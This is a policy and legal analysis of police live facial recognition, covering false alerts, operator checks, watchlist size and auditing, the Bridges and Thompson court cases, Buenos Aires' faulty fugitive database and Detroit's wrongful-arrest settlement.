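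Officers told a man whom facial recognition had mistaken for someone on a watchlist that he was wanted. When he asked what for, they replied, "that's what we're here to find out", according to the BBC's *'Facial recognition tech mistook me for wanted man'* (2025). Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted the match but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. They asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he declined. He showed them a picture of his passport on his phone. The officers checked what the Police National Computer held about his brother and let him go, after about half an hour by his account.

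Software will keep confusing brothers who look alike, and a wanted man's brother is more likely than a random stranger to live nearby and walk past the van. The human check partly worked, because the officers suspected that the match was wrong, but they continued the stop. They expected the man they had stopped to prove his innocence on the basis of an uncertain match, and threatened to arrest him when he would not do so in the way they wanted.

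After Shaun Thompson took the force to court, it reviewed its rules, replaced them in September 2024, and later settled his original claim with a payment. Under the new policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop, and is not sufficient grounds by itself for an arrest, a search or detention. The policy also sets out a "general expectation" that officers will speak to the person, subject to their assessment of the match, which comes close to putting the presumption to intervene in writing. If someone is "non-compliant", an officer who honestly believes it necessary may arrest them first and make the checks as soon as practicable afterwards. An officer could still read "non-compliant" as including someone who politely refuses to give their fingerprints.

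### What the check adds today

False alerts are now much rarer in London. Holgate and Farbey report that 2.1 per cent of alerts were false between January and 10 September 2024. The force raised its threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 and then to 0.64 that July, and none of its 453 alerts from 11 September to the end of the year were recorded as false. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025 it had 12 false alerts, four of which led to no contact with the person.

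Officers therefore caught at most four of the 12 errors before approaching the person, and some of those four people may instead have been lost in the crowd. With so few cases, the share of errors that officers catch could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* gives the force's own account of ten false alerts in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the people, spoke briefly to the other six and arrested nobody because of a false match.

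That good record is probably due mostly to the software and its settings. When 99.5 per cent of alerts are correct, an operator who accepts every alert will be wrong once in 200, and over a year of such work the operator learns to accept them. If the force later lowered its threshold, it would be relying on operators who had had little practice at rejecting alerts.

### What an operator procedure should contain

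The procedure should first establish who decides whether to act on an alert. The Home Office's operating procedure for immigration enforcement has separate sections for the operator, the engagement officer and the system engineer, which is a sensible start. Radio messages should make clear whether officers are to keep the person in sight or stop them. Fussey and Murray found that the London teams did not clearly separate these instructions. If street officers also receive the images, they should be able to call off a stop but not start one that the operator has rejected.

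Training should include a test of how well operators tell faces apart. South Wales Police trained its operators in about three hours and never measured this. A force can test candidates on pairs of watchlist and street images with known answers, including lookalikes and siblings, and choose the people who do best. It can then mix unannounced test alerts into ordinary shifts, as airports do with images of weapons on X-ray screens. A supervisor has to know which alerts are tests, so that nobody goes looking for a person who isn't there. The screen should hide the similarity score and the offence until the operator has recorded a decision, unless officers need a warning about violence.

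The time available to check an alert depends on how far the officers stand from the cameras. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers ten metres in about seven seconds and 40 metres in nearly half a minute. In Stratford the officers stood almost under the cameras, which left operators only a few seconds. Fussey and Murray recommend giving operators more time, even if officers lose some people. The procedure should also specify what officers do if time runs out. In a trial where most alerts are wrong, they should let the person go. If 99 per cent are right, letting people go would mean missing about a hundred wanted people for each innocent person spared. It then makes more sense for an officer to approach and ask questions, with the officer's behaviour as the main safeguard.

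The log should include every alert, accepted or rejected, with the time, the score, the operator's reason and whether street officers acted against the decision. Rejected alerts are the only evidence of how often operators reject a correct match. A second reviewer should check a sample without seeing the first decision, before the images are deleted, which in South Wales meant within 24 hours. Acceptance rates for each operator would show which operators have stopped rejecting alerts. The log would also show whether a photograph keeps matching different people.

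In its trials, the Metropolitan Police sensibly told officers to explain that the person had triggered an alert and to ask for a name to check whether the alert was accurate. Officers may also compare the person with details on the record, such as age, height or tattoos, before asking for anything else. They should let the person show a passport or bank card but never demand one. English law lets an officer take fingerprints in the street without consent only if the officer reasonably suspects the person of an offence and cannot establish, or has good reason to doubt, their name. An officer who no longer believes the match has lost the main reason for that suspicion, so the procedure should tell officers to end the stop then, apologise and explain how to complain. If the person is a child, it should also require that only one officer does the talking and that nobody takes hold of the child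 unless there is an immediate danger.

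## Who goes on a watchlist

Before turning on the cameras, a police force decides whom to put on the watchlist, which photographs to use, how many names to load, and when to refresh or delete them. Those decisions settle whether the police had a good reason to look for someone and whether they still have one. An officer who checks an alert cannot tell either from comparing two faces.

### From "possible interest" to fixed categories

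South Wales Police drew its trial lists from seven groups, which the Court of Appeal set out in *Bridges*. Most were fairly definite, such as people wanted on warrants, escaped prisoners, suspects and missing persons. But the force could also list anyone whose presence at an event caused concern, and anyone "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. People could not tell from that wording whether they might be on the list, and the court found the rules too loose.

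The lists were broad even without the vaguest group. In Cardiff on 21 December 2017, the force loaded one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone it suspected of a crime in its area. If no names appeared twice, that makes 919 people, more than the 400 to 800 that the court gave as the usual range. At a defence exhibition the following March, the 161 suspects on the list were linked to offences ranging from the most minor to the most serious.

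Police forces now use their own policies and the College of Policing's national guidance, *Watchlist* (2022). Holgate and Farbey quote the Metropolitan Police's categories in full. The table compares the Metropolitan Police's rules for its most common kind of deployment, at a crime hotspot, with its rules for searches based on specific intelligence.

| | South Wales trials, 2017–2019 | College of Policing guidance | Metropolitan Police policy since September 2024 |
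|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects | Any crime | Any offence | Any serious crime, or a lesser recordable offence of a type common at the hotspot |
| People under court orders | No separate group | If being at the location would breach the order | If a breach could lead to arrest and the order relates to a type of offence common at the hotspot |
| Missing people | Yes | If at medium risk of harm or above | Yes, at places where missing people are likely to be, or on specific intelligence |
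| Victims, witnesses and associates | No separate group | By exception, with written reasons | Victims of serious crime only, on specific intelligence |
| People of general intelligence interest | Yes | No | No |

London's rules are tighter than the College's for suspects and witnesses, but looser for people under court orders. Under the College's rules, police can put a man on a watchlist for Oxford Street if a court order bans him from it. London's police can also list him for streets where he is free to walk, as long as his order concerns a qualifying type of offence. Officers who stop him there can check whether he is keeping to his conditions, but he may have done nothing wrong.

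That may partly explain why fewer than half of London's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Of the 962 people arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force itself, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*.

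The London rules are also broader at large events and at sites such as airports, where the force may list anyone with a conviction or caution under the Terrorism Act 2000 or several related laws, even if they are not currently wanted. It used this kind of deployment at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November.

The College's category for witnesses and associates has drawn a more basic objection. Its guidance gives the example of a gang knife attack in which the only camera footage shows bystanders who probably saw it. A letter in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Communications related to use of live facial recognition* argues that witnesses have usually agreed to help, so the police already know who they are. The bystanders in the College's example have not agreed to help, and some may have good reason to fear that the gang will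 see them talking to officers. The College asks forces to consider this risk and suggests keeping such people on a separate part of the list so that officers do not treat them as suspects.

### Who signs it off

The College expects an authorising officer to approve the criteria for each list. That officer must also approve any photograph that did not come from the police, and should receive legal and technical advice before a force lists a child under 13. Young children are harder to recognise and easier to confuse with one another, so listing one can cause misses and false alerts. In London, the officer who wants the cameras fills in a form naming the main types of crime at the location, and an authorising officer approves those crime types.

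In practice the authorising officer approves categories of people. The College also wants a review before each deployment to ensure that every image meets the tests of necessity and proportionality. According to Computer Weekly, senior officers told a House of Lords committee that they select images by the crime category attached to them and do not assess the threat each person poses in the particular setting. Assessing each person would be very hard with long lists. Spending one minute on each of 15,500 entries would take about 260 hours, and the College says forces should import the list no more than 24 hours before a deployment starts.

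### How long the lists have become

The Court of Appeal understood that the limit of 2,000 images on South Wales watchlists came only from the software. In January 2020 the Metropolitan Police announced watchlists of up to 2,500 suspects, mostly wanted for serious violence, gun and knife crime or child sexual exploitation (Thompson, 2020, *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*). Within five years its lists were about six times as long.

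| Deployments | People on the list |
|---|---|
| South Wales trials, 2017–2019 | Usually 400 to 800 |
| Last six London trials, 2018–2019 | 306 to 2,401 |
| London, limit announced in January 2020 | 2,500 |
| London, September 2024 to May 2025 | 13,419 to 19,199, average 15,537 |
| Essex, 2026 | 1,872 to 2,645 |
| Holyhead port, November 2025 | 1,942, then 4,867 |
| Holyhead port, February 2026 | 6,535 |

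The College says a list should not be "excessive" for its purpose but sets no maximum size. London's planners favoured longer lists during the trials because they expected more matches. Fussey and Murray found no clear relationship between list length and matches. The shortest of the six deployments they watched, with a list of 489, produced one alert for every 98 people listed, while the first Soho deployment, with 2,226, produced one for every 445. Crowd size and hours of operation also varied, so these figures don't show that longer lists are useless, only that the planners had little evidence for expanding them.

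The Holyhead figures come from a small trial. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document* describes a time-limited proof of concept at a UK port, meant to find people returning in breach of deportation orders. The government's log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, shows that the watchlist more than doubled within about two weeks and had more than tripled by February. The cameras had scanned only about 7,500 faces by the end of November, too few to establish the false alert rate at any of these watchlist sizes.

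### Why length is a safety setting

A longer watchlist produces more false alerts. If p is the chance that the software wrongly matches a stranger with one image, and the list has N images, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is tiny, this is very close to N × p, so the National Physical Laboratory could scale its results in proportion to list length. For the Corsight software it tested, p was about one in 100 million.

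In the earlier example of 100,000 passers-by, 20 of them wanted, a list of 18,000 gave 17 false alerts and a precision of 51 per cent. With a list of 1,800, the FPIR falls from 0.017 to 0.002 per cent:

- Correct alerts: 20 × 0.89 = 17.8
- False alerts: 99,980 × 0.00002 = 2.0
- Precision: 17.8 ÷ 19.8 = 90 per cent

The software and the crowd are the same, but officers now deal with two false alerts instead of 17.

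This calculation assumes that the shorter list still includes all 20 wanted people who walk past. If the force had deleted nine names in ten at random, only about two of the 20 would remain on the list. The software would then raise about two correct alerts and two false ones, and precision would return to roughly half. Shortening a list improves precision only if the force removes the people least likely to walk past.

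A force can base its rule for adding names on how many correct and false alerts each name is likely to produce. In a crowd of 100,000, every 1,060 names added produce about one false alert. For a name to produce as many correct alerts as false ones, the person needs about a 1 in 950 chance of walking past the camera. A force might reasonably accept a much lower chance when looking for a murderer, but not when looking for a shoplifter.

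London's policy requires ordinary suspects on a hotspot list to have a link to the type of crime at the location, but people wanted by the courts, suspects in serious crimes and high-risk offenders under special supervision may go on any hotspot list. Shaun Thompson's lawyer pointed out that a person who lived and offended in south-west London could be on a list for the north-east. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, replied that as long as a list can locate some people, extra names mean "no more or less intrusion on the human rights of innocent people". That is true of the scanning, since the camera measures every face however long the list is, but not of false alerts. The judges cite the laboratory's finding that the false alert rate was ten times as high with 10,000 names as with 1,000.

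The police's better argument for long lists is that false alerts in London are now very rare. From January to early September 2024, the force had one false alert for every 33,435 faces. After it raised the threshold, it had only ten in the year to September 2025. Halving its lists at random that year would have avoided about five false alerts and lost roughly 480 arrests, a trade few people would accept.

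A higher match threshold keeps false alerts from long watchlists to a tolerable level, but it also makes the software miss more of the people on them. Long lists are also harder to keep accurate. On average, the system identified about nine people per deployment from a list of more than 15,000, so on any given day nearly all the entries only add to the chance of a mistake and the number of records to keep up to date.

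### People the courts had already dealt with

During the London trials, officers built the watchlists largely by hand. According to Fussey and Murray, they usually began with the force's database of arrest warrants, which contained no photographs. They then looked up each person's custody picture, offence and national record number in other systems and retyped the details. Sometimes they had to screenshot and crop the photograph. The databases updated at different speeds, so the list was always somewhat out of date.

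The force had publicly committed to reviewing each watchlist no more than two days before an operation. For the Soho deployments in December 2018, it built the list nearly two weeks ahead. It dropped the commitment from its paperwork before the Romford deployments in 2019.

In Soho the software flagged a man listed as wanted for serious violence. He told officers that the courts had already dealt with that case, and a more recent national record showed that police now wanted him only for malicious communications. Officers arrested him for that offence, although it was probably not serious enough to have put him on the list. In Romford the software correctly recognised a 15-year-old boy whose case was also over. Officers stopped and questioned him, and he set off a second alert when he walked past again that afternoon.

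These two people account for two of the eight alerts that the researchers confirmed as correct. Both alerts count as successes by the usual measures because the software matched the right face, so a force that reports only precision will never detect this kind of error. Its log needs a separate outcome for cases where the software recognised someone correctly but the police had no current reason to stop them.

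The criteria for inclusion also shifted. At Stratford, officers mentioned violence, missing people and matters of "local interest". From Soho onwards, the stated criterion was violent offences, which was clearer. But at least once, officers asked to add names minutes before the cameras went on. Some officers told the researchers that names came straight from the force's crime reports, which include unfiltered statements from victims and witnesses. Others in the force disputed this. If it happened, an unchecked accusation could have been enough to put someone on the list.

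The College's 24-hour rule should prevent a force from using a two-week-old list, provided that the force goes back to the original records each time. London's policy also requires the force to delete each list within 24 hours, but a force can delete a list on time and then load a saved copy at the next location. The copy would still include anyone the courts had dealt with in between. The claimants in the 2026 case noticed that some London lists from 2023 and 2024 were exactly the same length as others used elsewhere. Holgate and Farbey agreed that coincidence did not easily explain this and that the force may have used the same list twice, though they reached no finding on it.

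### Photographs of people never convicted

Most watchlist photographs are custody images. By July 2016 the Police National Database held more than 19 million of these, over 16 million of them searchable by face. Many were repeat images of the same people, and some showed people who had never been convicted of anything.

By early 2018 the Metropolitan Police had added about 60,000 images to the national database, all of convicted people. Fussey and Murray presume that this was because a court had ruled that the force's policy of keeping photographs of unconvicted people was unlawful. In 2019, whether police databases generally could keep such photographs was still under review.

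Police have a practical reason to keep arrest photographs. If a court later issues a warrant for someone, a photograph from an earlier arrest may be the only good one available. The objection is that an arrest requires only suspicion, and people released without charge should not remain in a criminal database for years.

For live facial recognition, an old photograph does no harm until the police have a current reason to put the person on a watchlist. The dispute over keeping photographs of people who were not convicted matters more for retrospective searches, because an innocent person in the gallery can come up as a possible match in a search for any crime. Still, the College of Policing allows only lawfully held images on a watchlist, so a force needs to know which of its photographs come from arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

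### Buenos Aires: accurate software, faulty records

In April 2019 the city of Buenos Aires connected facial recognition software to some of its street cameras to find fugitives. When the software matched a passer-by to the national list of wanted people, officers went to detain that person, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires' Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*.

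Officials updated the list every morning at seven, so it was current by the College's standard, but it was full of mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *Argentina* (2020) found duplicate entries, several identity numbers for one person, and a three-year-old listed as wanted for aggravated robbery. When officials cleaned up the list in 2020, it shrank from 46,000 records to 33,000.

Guillermo Ibarrola spent time in custody because someone had entered his identity number in the record of another man with the same name. "The facial recognition system worked correctly, the database was wrong," he told a reporter supported by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. At least 140 other database errors led to police checks or arrests. An operator comparing the two faces could not have caught the error in Ibarrola's case, because the photograph on the list was his.

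The legal case uncovered a different problem. The law allowed the city to search only for people on the fugitive list or named in a court order. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) reports that the city retrieved biometric data from the national identity registry about ten million times. According to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality of the use of the Fugitive Facial Recognition System* (2023), those queries covered 7.5 million people. That is more than 160 people for every entry on the fugitive list at its longest. A technical examination also found that the city had loaded 15,459 people who were not on the fugitive list into the search system.

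CELS, an Argentine human rights organisation, helped bring the case, and Amnesty had campaigned against the system, so neither is neutral. But the figures came out of the court proceedings, and the courts acted on them. They suspended the system in 2022, a judge ruled that September that the city had implemented it unconstitutionally, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in April 2023. The system was still out of use in 2026. The city's written rules had set strict limits in 2019, but the city had no effective body to check whether anyone followed them.

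### Auditing a list

Somebody who did not build the list should check it before the cameras go on, because the force will delete it within a day.

1. **Reasons.** Each entry should give the category, the offence and the record it came from. Remove anyone listed only for "local interest" or "intelligence".
2. **Currency.** On the day, draw 300 entries at random and look each one up in the national records. If none is out of date, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the whole list are. On a list of 15,537, that still allows up to about 155 people whom officers might stop for nothing.
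3. **Identity.** For the same 300, check that the name, date of birth, record number and photograph belong to one person. Search the whole list for duplicates and impossible ages.
4. **Photographs.** Record the source and date of each one, the legal basis for holding it, and whether the arrest led to a conviction. Check that the authorising officer approved every image from outside the police.
5. **Length.** Multiply the expected crowd by the FPIR for a list of this length to get the expected number of false alerts. If the list is longer than any the force has tested, test again or shorten it.
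6. **Children, victims and witnesses.** Read the written reasons for every one of these entries, not just a sample, and check that officers on the street will know that a victim or witness is not a suspect.
7. **Unauthorised names.** Compare the names in the software with the names on the approved list, and the log of database queries with both. Either comparison would have exposed the problem in Buenos Aires.
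8. **Results.** After the deployment, count the alerts, arrests and out-of-date entries for each category. Ask the authorising officer to justify keeping any category that repeatedly finds nobody.
9. **Deletion.** Confirm that the force has deleted the list and every copy. Keep the number of people in each category, the time of import and the audit results, but no names or faces. If the next list is exactly the same length, find out whether someone has reused the old one.

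## Court rulings and the redesign that followed

Edward Bridges said that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice in Cardiff, in Queen Street on 21 December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition the following March. He argued that the rules behind the trial were too weak to justify the scans, but did not claim that the system had mistaken him for somebody else. The force could not check whether its cameras had captured his face, so it accepted his account.

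Bridges, backed by the civil liberties organisation Liberty, went to court in October 2018. The High Court dismissed his claim in September 2019. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of its five grounds. The two sides had cooperated so that judges could give guidance while the technology was still on trial, before forces adopted it nationally.

| Ground of appeal | What Bridges argued | Result |
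|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal basis | The rules left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where | Upheld |
| 2. Proportionality | The court below had ignored the effect on everyone else the cameras scanned | Rejected |
| 3. Data protection assessment | The force's written assessment rested on mistakes of law | Upheld |
| 4. Policy document | The force lacked an adequate policy on handling sensitive data | Rejected |
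| 5. Equality duty | The force had not properly looked into whether the software was biased | Upheld |

### No rule on whom to look for, or where

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the state may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". Published police policies can count as law for this purpose if they tell people what to expect and put real limits on officers' discretion. The more intrusive the power, the more precise the rules must be. The judges considered live facial recognition more intrusive than keeping photographs of people but less intrusive than keeping their fingerprints and DNA. The technology was new and automated, used data that Parliament classes as sensitive, and scanned crowds of people in whom the police had no interest.

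By the time of the appeal, everyone agreed that the police had the power to use facial recognition. The judges asked the force's barrister what limited that power.

Several documents cited in the case covered watchlists. One let the force list people "where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anybody who interested the police. The operating procedure told staff to consider the length of the list, the quality and source of each image, and the reason for including it. It also capped false alerts at one in 1,000, but the force set no limit on the kinds of people it could search for.

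The force had even less to show on how it chose locations. According to the data protection assessment, it had used the technology at every type of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas, because it was still testing it. The judges saw this as only a description of what the force had done, with no limit on what it might do next, although varied venues are a sensible way to learn how cameras perform in different places. A commander normally had to approve each deployment but had no criteria to apply. As an example of a proper limit, the judges mentioned a rule that officers must have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist will be at the location. A test plan that named each venue, the reason for choosing it and the people the force would look for there might have met much of this objection.

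The judges wanted the rules to require the almost instant deletion of unmatched faces, which the force's policy described but did not require. Because deletion is part of what makes the scanning lawful, a force cannot suspend it during a pilot to learn who passed the cameras. The judges did not ask for an Act of Parliament, and they left open whether the rules should be national or local.

### Why the proportionality argument failed

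Even when the rules are clear, an interference with private life must be proportionate. Courts ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. Bridges disputed only whether the balance was fair.

The High Court had found the balance fair. The police had used the cameras openly, for a few hours, in a small area, to look for particular people. On the first day, they made two arrests. On the second day, the software recognised a woman who had made a false bomb report about the same exhibition the year before, but the police took no action. Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, replied that the court should have counted the effect on everyone the cameras scanned.

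The Court of Appeal gave two reasons for disagreeing. First, Bridges had complained only about the use of the technology against himself, on two occasions, and not about a general policy, which might have called for a wider balance. Second, the effect on each of the others was as negligible as the effect on him, and the judges wrote that adding them together changed nothing because "It is not a question of simple multiplication."

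That reasoning is easier to accept for people whose data the software deletes at once than for people it wrongly flags. False alerts do multiply with the size of the crowd. Two of the ten alerts in Queen Street were wrong, and the police acted on one of them. The person wrongly flagged in that case had a much stronger complaint than Bridges but was not in court.

The judges did not need to decide this ground, because they had already ruled against the police trial for its lack of clear rules. They decided it anyway because both sides had argued it in full, and their decision has since been influential in London.

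### An assessment with a false premise

The third ground concerned the data protection impact assessment, in which an organisation must set out the risks its plans pose to people's rights and how it will reduce them. The judges thought some of the criticism unfair, because the force had discussed Article 8 and had stated that it meant to scan as many people as possible. The assessment failed because the force had wrongly concluded that the trial would comply with Article 8. It had overlooked the lack of limits on who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used, so it could not have weighed the resulting risks. A lawyer from outside the project, asked to challenge that conclusion, might have prevented the failure.

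The Court of Appeal was more lenient on the fourth ground, which concerned the separate policy document that the law requires for sensitive data. The High Court had doubted whether the force's version was detailed enough but had declined to rule on it, and the Court of Appeal agreed with that approach. Both deployments took place before the relevant Act came into force, the Information Commissioner (the data protection regulator) considered the document just adequate, and the force had since revised it to follow her new template. The judges accepted that such a document would develop over time.

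### The equality duty during a trial

The judges allowed no such leeway on equality. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty grew out of the 1999 inquiry into how the police had handled the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. It governs how a public body reaches a decision and is separate from the ban on discrimination.

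Bridges argued that the force had never properly tried to find out whether the NEC software was biased, though he did not allege that it was. The force had completed an equality assessment in April 2017, just before the trial began, and had not done another. The High Court had sensed "an air of unreality" in his argument because nobody had firm evidence of bias in this product. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the equality duty exists to make public bodies look for such evidence and take reasonable steps to get it if it does not exist.

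The High Court had also been satisfied that the force kept reviewing its results, and considered this the right approach for a trial. The Court of Appeal rejected that view (paragraph 200). It held that the duty is the same whether or not a project is a trial, and that if anything it is "all the more important" to gather the relevant information before or during one. The judges did not explain why, but there are good reasons. A force knows least about its system during a trial, and can most easily change or abandon it then. South Wales Police was also leading the national testing, so other forces were likely to copy its mistakes. The people walking through Cardiff had not volunteered, and the software could wrongly flag them whether or not the force called the exercise a trial.

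The force offered three answers, and the judges rejected each.

- **The human check.** Nobody would be stopped unless an operator and an officer on the street had both decided to act. The judges replied that the duty concerns what the force finds out beforehand, which a later check cannot supply. They added that English judges have long had to warn juries about mistaken identification.
- **The alert log.** A police constable had found almost no difference between groups among the people flagged, but he did not know the makeup of the crowd that had passed the cameras.
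- **The manufacturer's assurance.** Paul Roberts, who worked for NEC, stated that the company had trained the algorithm on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release the details, which were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University and Bridges's expert witness, said that nobody could rule out bias on that basis.

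The judges did not try to settle the disagreement between Roberts and Jain. They accepted that NEC might have understandable reasons for secrecy, but the police could not pass their duty to a supplier. The force had never checked for itself or asked anyone independent to do so, and it had obtained Roberts's statement only because Bridges had sued.

A description of the training data would not have shown whether the software was biased, because an algorithm trained on a balanced set of faces can still make more mistakes with some groups than others. Having already licensed the software, the force could have tested it on volunteers and counted the errors without seeing NEC's data, as the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) later did.

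The duty does not require the impossible, and a force that has seriously considered the evidence decides how much weight to give it. A force that found a modest difference between groups might satisfy the duty and continue using the technology, although it could still face a discrimination claim.

### How the police responded

The Court of Appeal granted only a declaration that the trial had been unlawful, the remedy both sides had agreed on. It did not ban the technology. South Wales Police did not appeal, and it stopped its deployments while it dealt with the defects.

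National bodies filled the gap in the rules. The College of Policing published guidance in 2022 on who may go on a watchlist and where forces may use the cameras. Since January 2022, under the government's revised surveillance camera code, chief officers should publish the categories of people they may put on a watchlist and their criteria for choosing when and where to deploy the cameras.

The NPL's street test, conducted two years after the judgment, addressed the equality ground. The laboratory completed its report in March 2023, nearly six years after the first deployment at the Champions League final. The test used footage from real police operations, so both forces were scanning the public again before they had the results.

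### London's three permitted uses

The Metropolitan Police rewrote its facial recognition policy in 2024. On 14 March, three weeks after officers wrongly stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge, it decided to review the old policy. In May, Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged that policy in court. The new one took effect on 11 September. Big Brother Watch credits the legal action with forcing the change, but the police had decided on the review before the claim began, though the lawsuit may still have influenced the result.

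Holgate and Farbey describe the 2024 policy at length. It allows live facial recognition for three purposes only:

- **Hotspots**, which are small areas with a lot of crime or where missing people are likely to be.
- **Protective security**, at critical national infrastructure or at public events where the force has intelligence of a threat.
- **Specific intelligence** that a particular person who qualifies for a watchlist is likely to be at a location.

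A deployment must also follow the watchlist rules for its purpose, take place at a permitted location, be publicised, and be approved by an authorising officer who considers it proportionate. The officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would work. The policy lists hospitals, schools, places of worship and polling stations among the places it treats as especially sensitive.

A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across that is in the top quarter of its police district either for its crime rate or for how fast that rate is rising. The force divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons with sides of 200 metres. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, their seriousness and the number of days on which they happened, and adjusts the score for crime in the surrounding hexagons. Officers can place the cameras in the hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres.

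Those rules are precise but cover a large area. If a quarter of the hexagons qualified and were scattered at random, about 87 per cent of all hexagons would be hotspots or border one (1 − 0.75⁷, because each hexagon has six neighbours). Crime is clustered, so the true share should be smaller, although areas with fast-rising crime add to it. Big Brother Watch says the definition allows cameras across "the vast majority of the city".

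### Why the High Court upheld the policy

Thompson and Carlo amended their claim to challenge the new policy. Holgate and Farbey heard the case in January 2026 and dismissed it on 21 April. They had to decide, as in the first ground of *Bridges*, whether the rules limited officers' discretion enough to count as law.

The claimants argued that the police could use the cameras at almost any busy place in London. The judges replied that a broad power is not necessarily arbitrary. Rules are arbitrary if they let officials act on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection", a phrase from an earlier ruling on stop and search. In London the purpose of a deployment determined who could be on the watchlist and where the cameras could go, and senior officers had to approve each deployment and justify it in writing. Some people on a hotspot watchlist need not have any connection with the area, but the judges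 thought the other conditions gave enough protection. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the number of passers-by plays no part in choosing hotspots, quiet places can qualify, and many busy ones do not.

The claimants also objected that officers could identify a hotspot from "operational experience", which sounded like guesswork. The judges read the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of crime in London. That knowledge can help officers judge whether an area is in the top quarter, but it cannot replace that requirement.

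The judges thought it significant that Squires, who also represented Thompson and Carlo, could not name a specific missing safeguard. At the first *Bridges* hearing he had listed five, including a rule that police reasonably suspect the people they want are in the area. In 2026 he relied mainly on the policy's overall reach. To measure that reach, the claimants had commissioned reports from Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London. The judges refused to admit the reports because they did not help to decide a point of law.

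The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, urged the court to treat the technology as more intrusive than the Court of Appeal had in 2020. Holgate and Farbey saw no significant change in how it worked. They also cited the Court of Appeal's remark that a negligible effect on each person does not grow when many people experience it. But the scale had grown greatly. South Wales Police may have scanned about 500,000 faces in its first two years, while the Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million in 2025, according to Big Brother Watch.

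### What the claimants did not argue

The ruling is narrower than it first appears. The claimants accepted that the police could lawfully use the technology in some circumstances. They did not argue that its use in London was unnecessary or disproportionate, that the policy breached data protection law, or that the force had neglected its equality duty. They raised the risk of discrimination only briefly, and the judges said they could not act on such thin submissions. The court considered the policy and a blank authorisation form, but not how officers had filled in the form for any deployment.

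The evidence on bias received little scrutiny. Nobody showed the judges the text of the NPL report. They relied on a statement by Lindsey Chiswick, the national police lead on facial recognition, that the report had found no statistically significant differences by sex or race. The claimants did not challenge her description, which is true at the main threshold of 0.60 but not for false alerts at 0.56.

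William Page of Birmingham Law School criticised the outcome on the legal blog Inforrm, blaming much of it on how the claimants framed their case. He called their failure to develop the discrimination argument a missed opportunity. An equality claim might have been harder to win than in 2020, because the Metropolitan Police had commissioned the kind of test that South Wales Police had not. But it would have required the force to explain how it had considered the effect of its choice of locations on Black Londoners, which the NPL did not study.

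Page also regrets that the judges did not rule on the reuse of watchlists or on permanent cameras, which they regarded as speculative. The fixed cameras in Croydon were already in use, but the force's written policy mainly covers vans and other temporary deployments. Page argues that the force should amend it.

Thompson said after the ruling that he intended to appeal. The campaign was still raising money for the appeal at the end of April 2026, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026). An appeal may not address the wider questions. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal refused to consider the Information Commissioner's broader arguments because they went beyond the grounds of appeal.

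### Detroit: a settlement that dictated procedure

In Detroit, litigation over a wrongful arrest changed what detectives must do. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters. A retrospective software search had linked a blurred image from a shop's security camera to an old driving licence photograph of him. Detectives put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, and the police held him for about 30 hours.

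The line-up added very little to the software's match, although it looked like a second piece of evidence. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the photographs with that same video was likely to choose him too.

Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's weaknesses, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit cases since 2017 in which detectives used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

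The Metropolitan Police also settled with Thompson, but that agreement covered money and legal costs, and the force wrote its new policy itself. That policy calls for "sufficient additional enquiries" before an arrest. Detroit's rule is more exact because it requires the further evidence to be independent of the software. A passport would meet that standard, but a second officer's comparison of the same two pictures would not.

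### Faults that no accuracy test was looking for

South Wales Police could have lost on the first ground even with perfect software, because error rates do not show whether a force has rules on whom it may look for. The judges found the fault in the force's rules by asking for them and reading the documents. They also noticed that an earlier privacy assessment let the force list people for intelligence purposes, while the later data protection assessment left that category out.

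The London case revealed similar problems. In June 2024 the Metropolitan Police accepted that parts of its old policy could make its approach seem more permissive than it intended. The claimants also found, from the force's published deployment figures, that it appeared to have reused watchlists. In Detroit, the problem was the order in which detectives had gathered their evidence.

The missing bias check was a different sort of failure, because a technical test could have measured bias but nobody had ordered one. Bridges's lawsuit showed that someone should have tested for bias, and the NPL later did.

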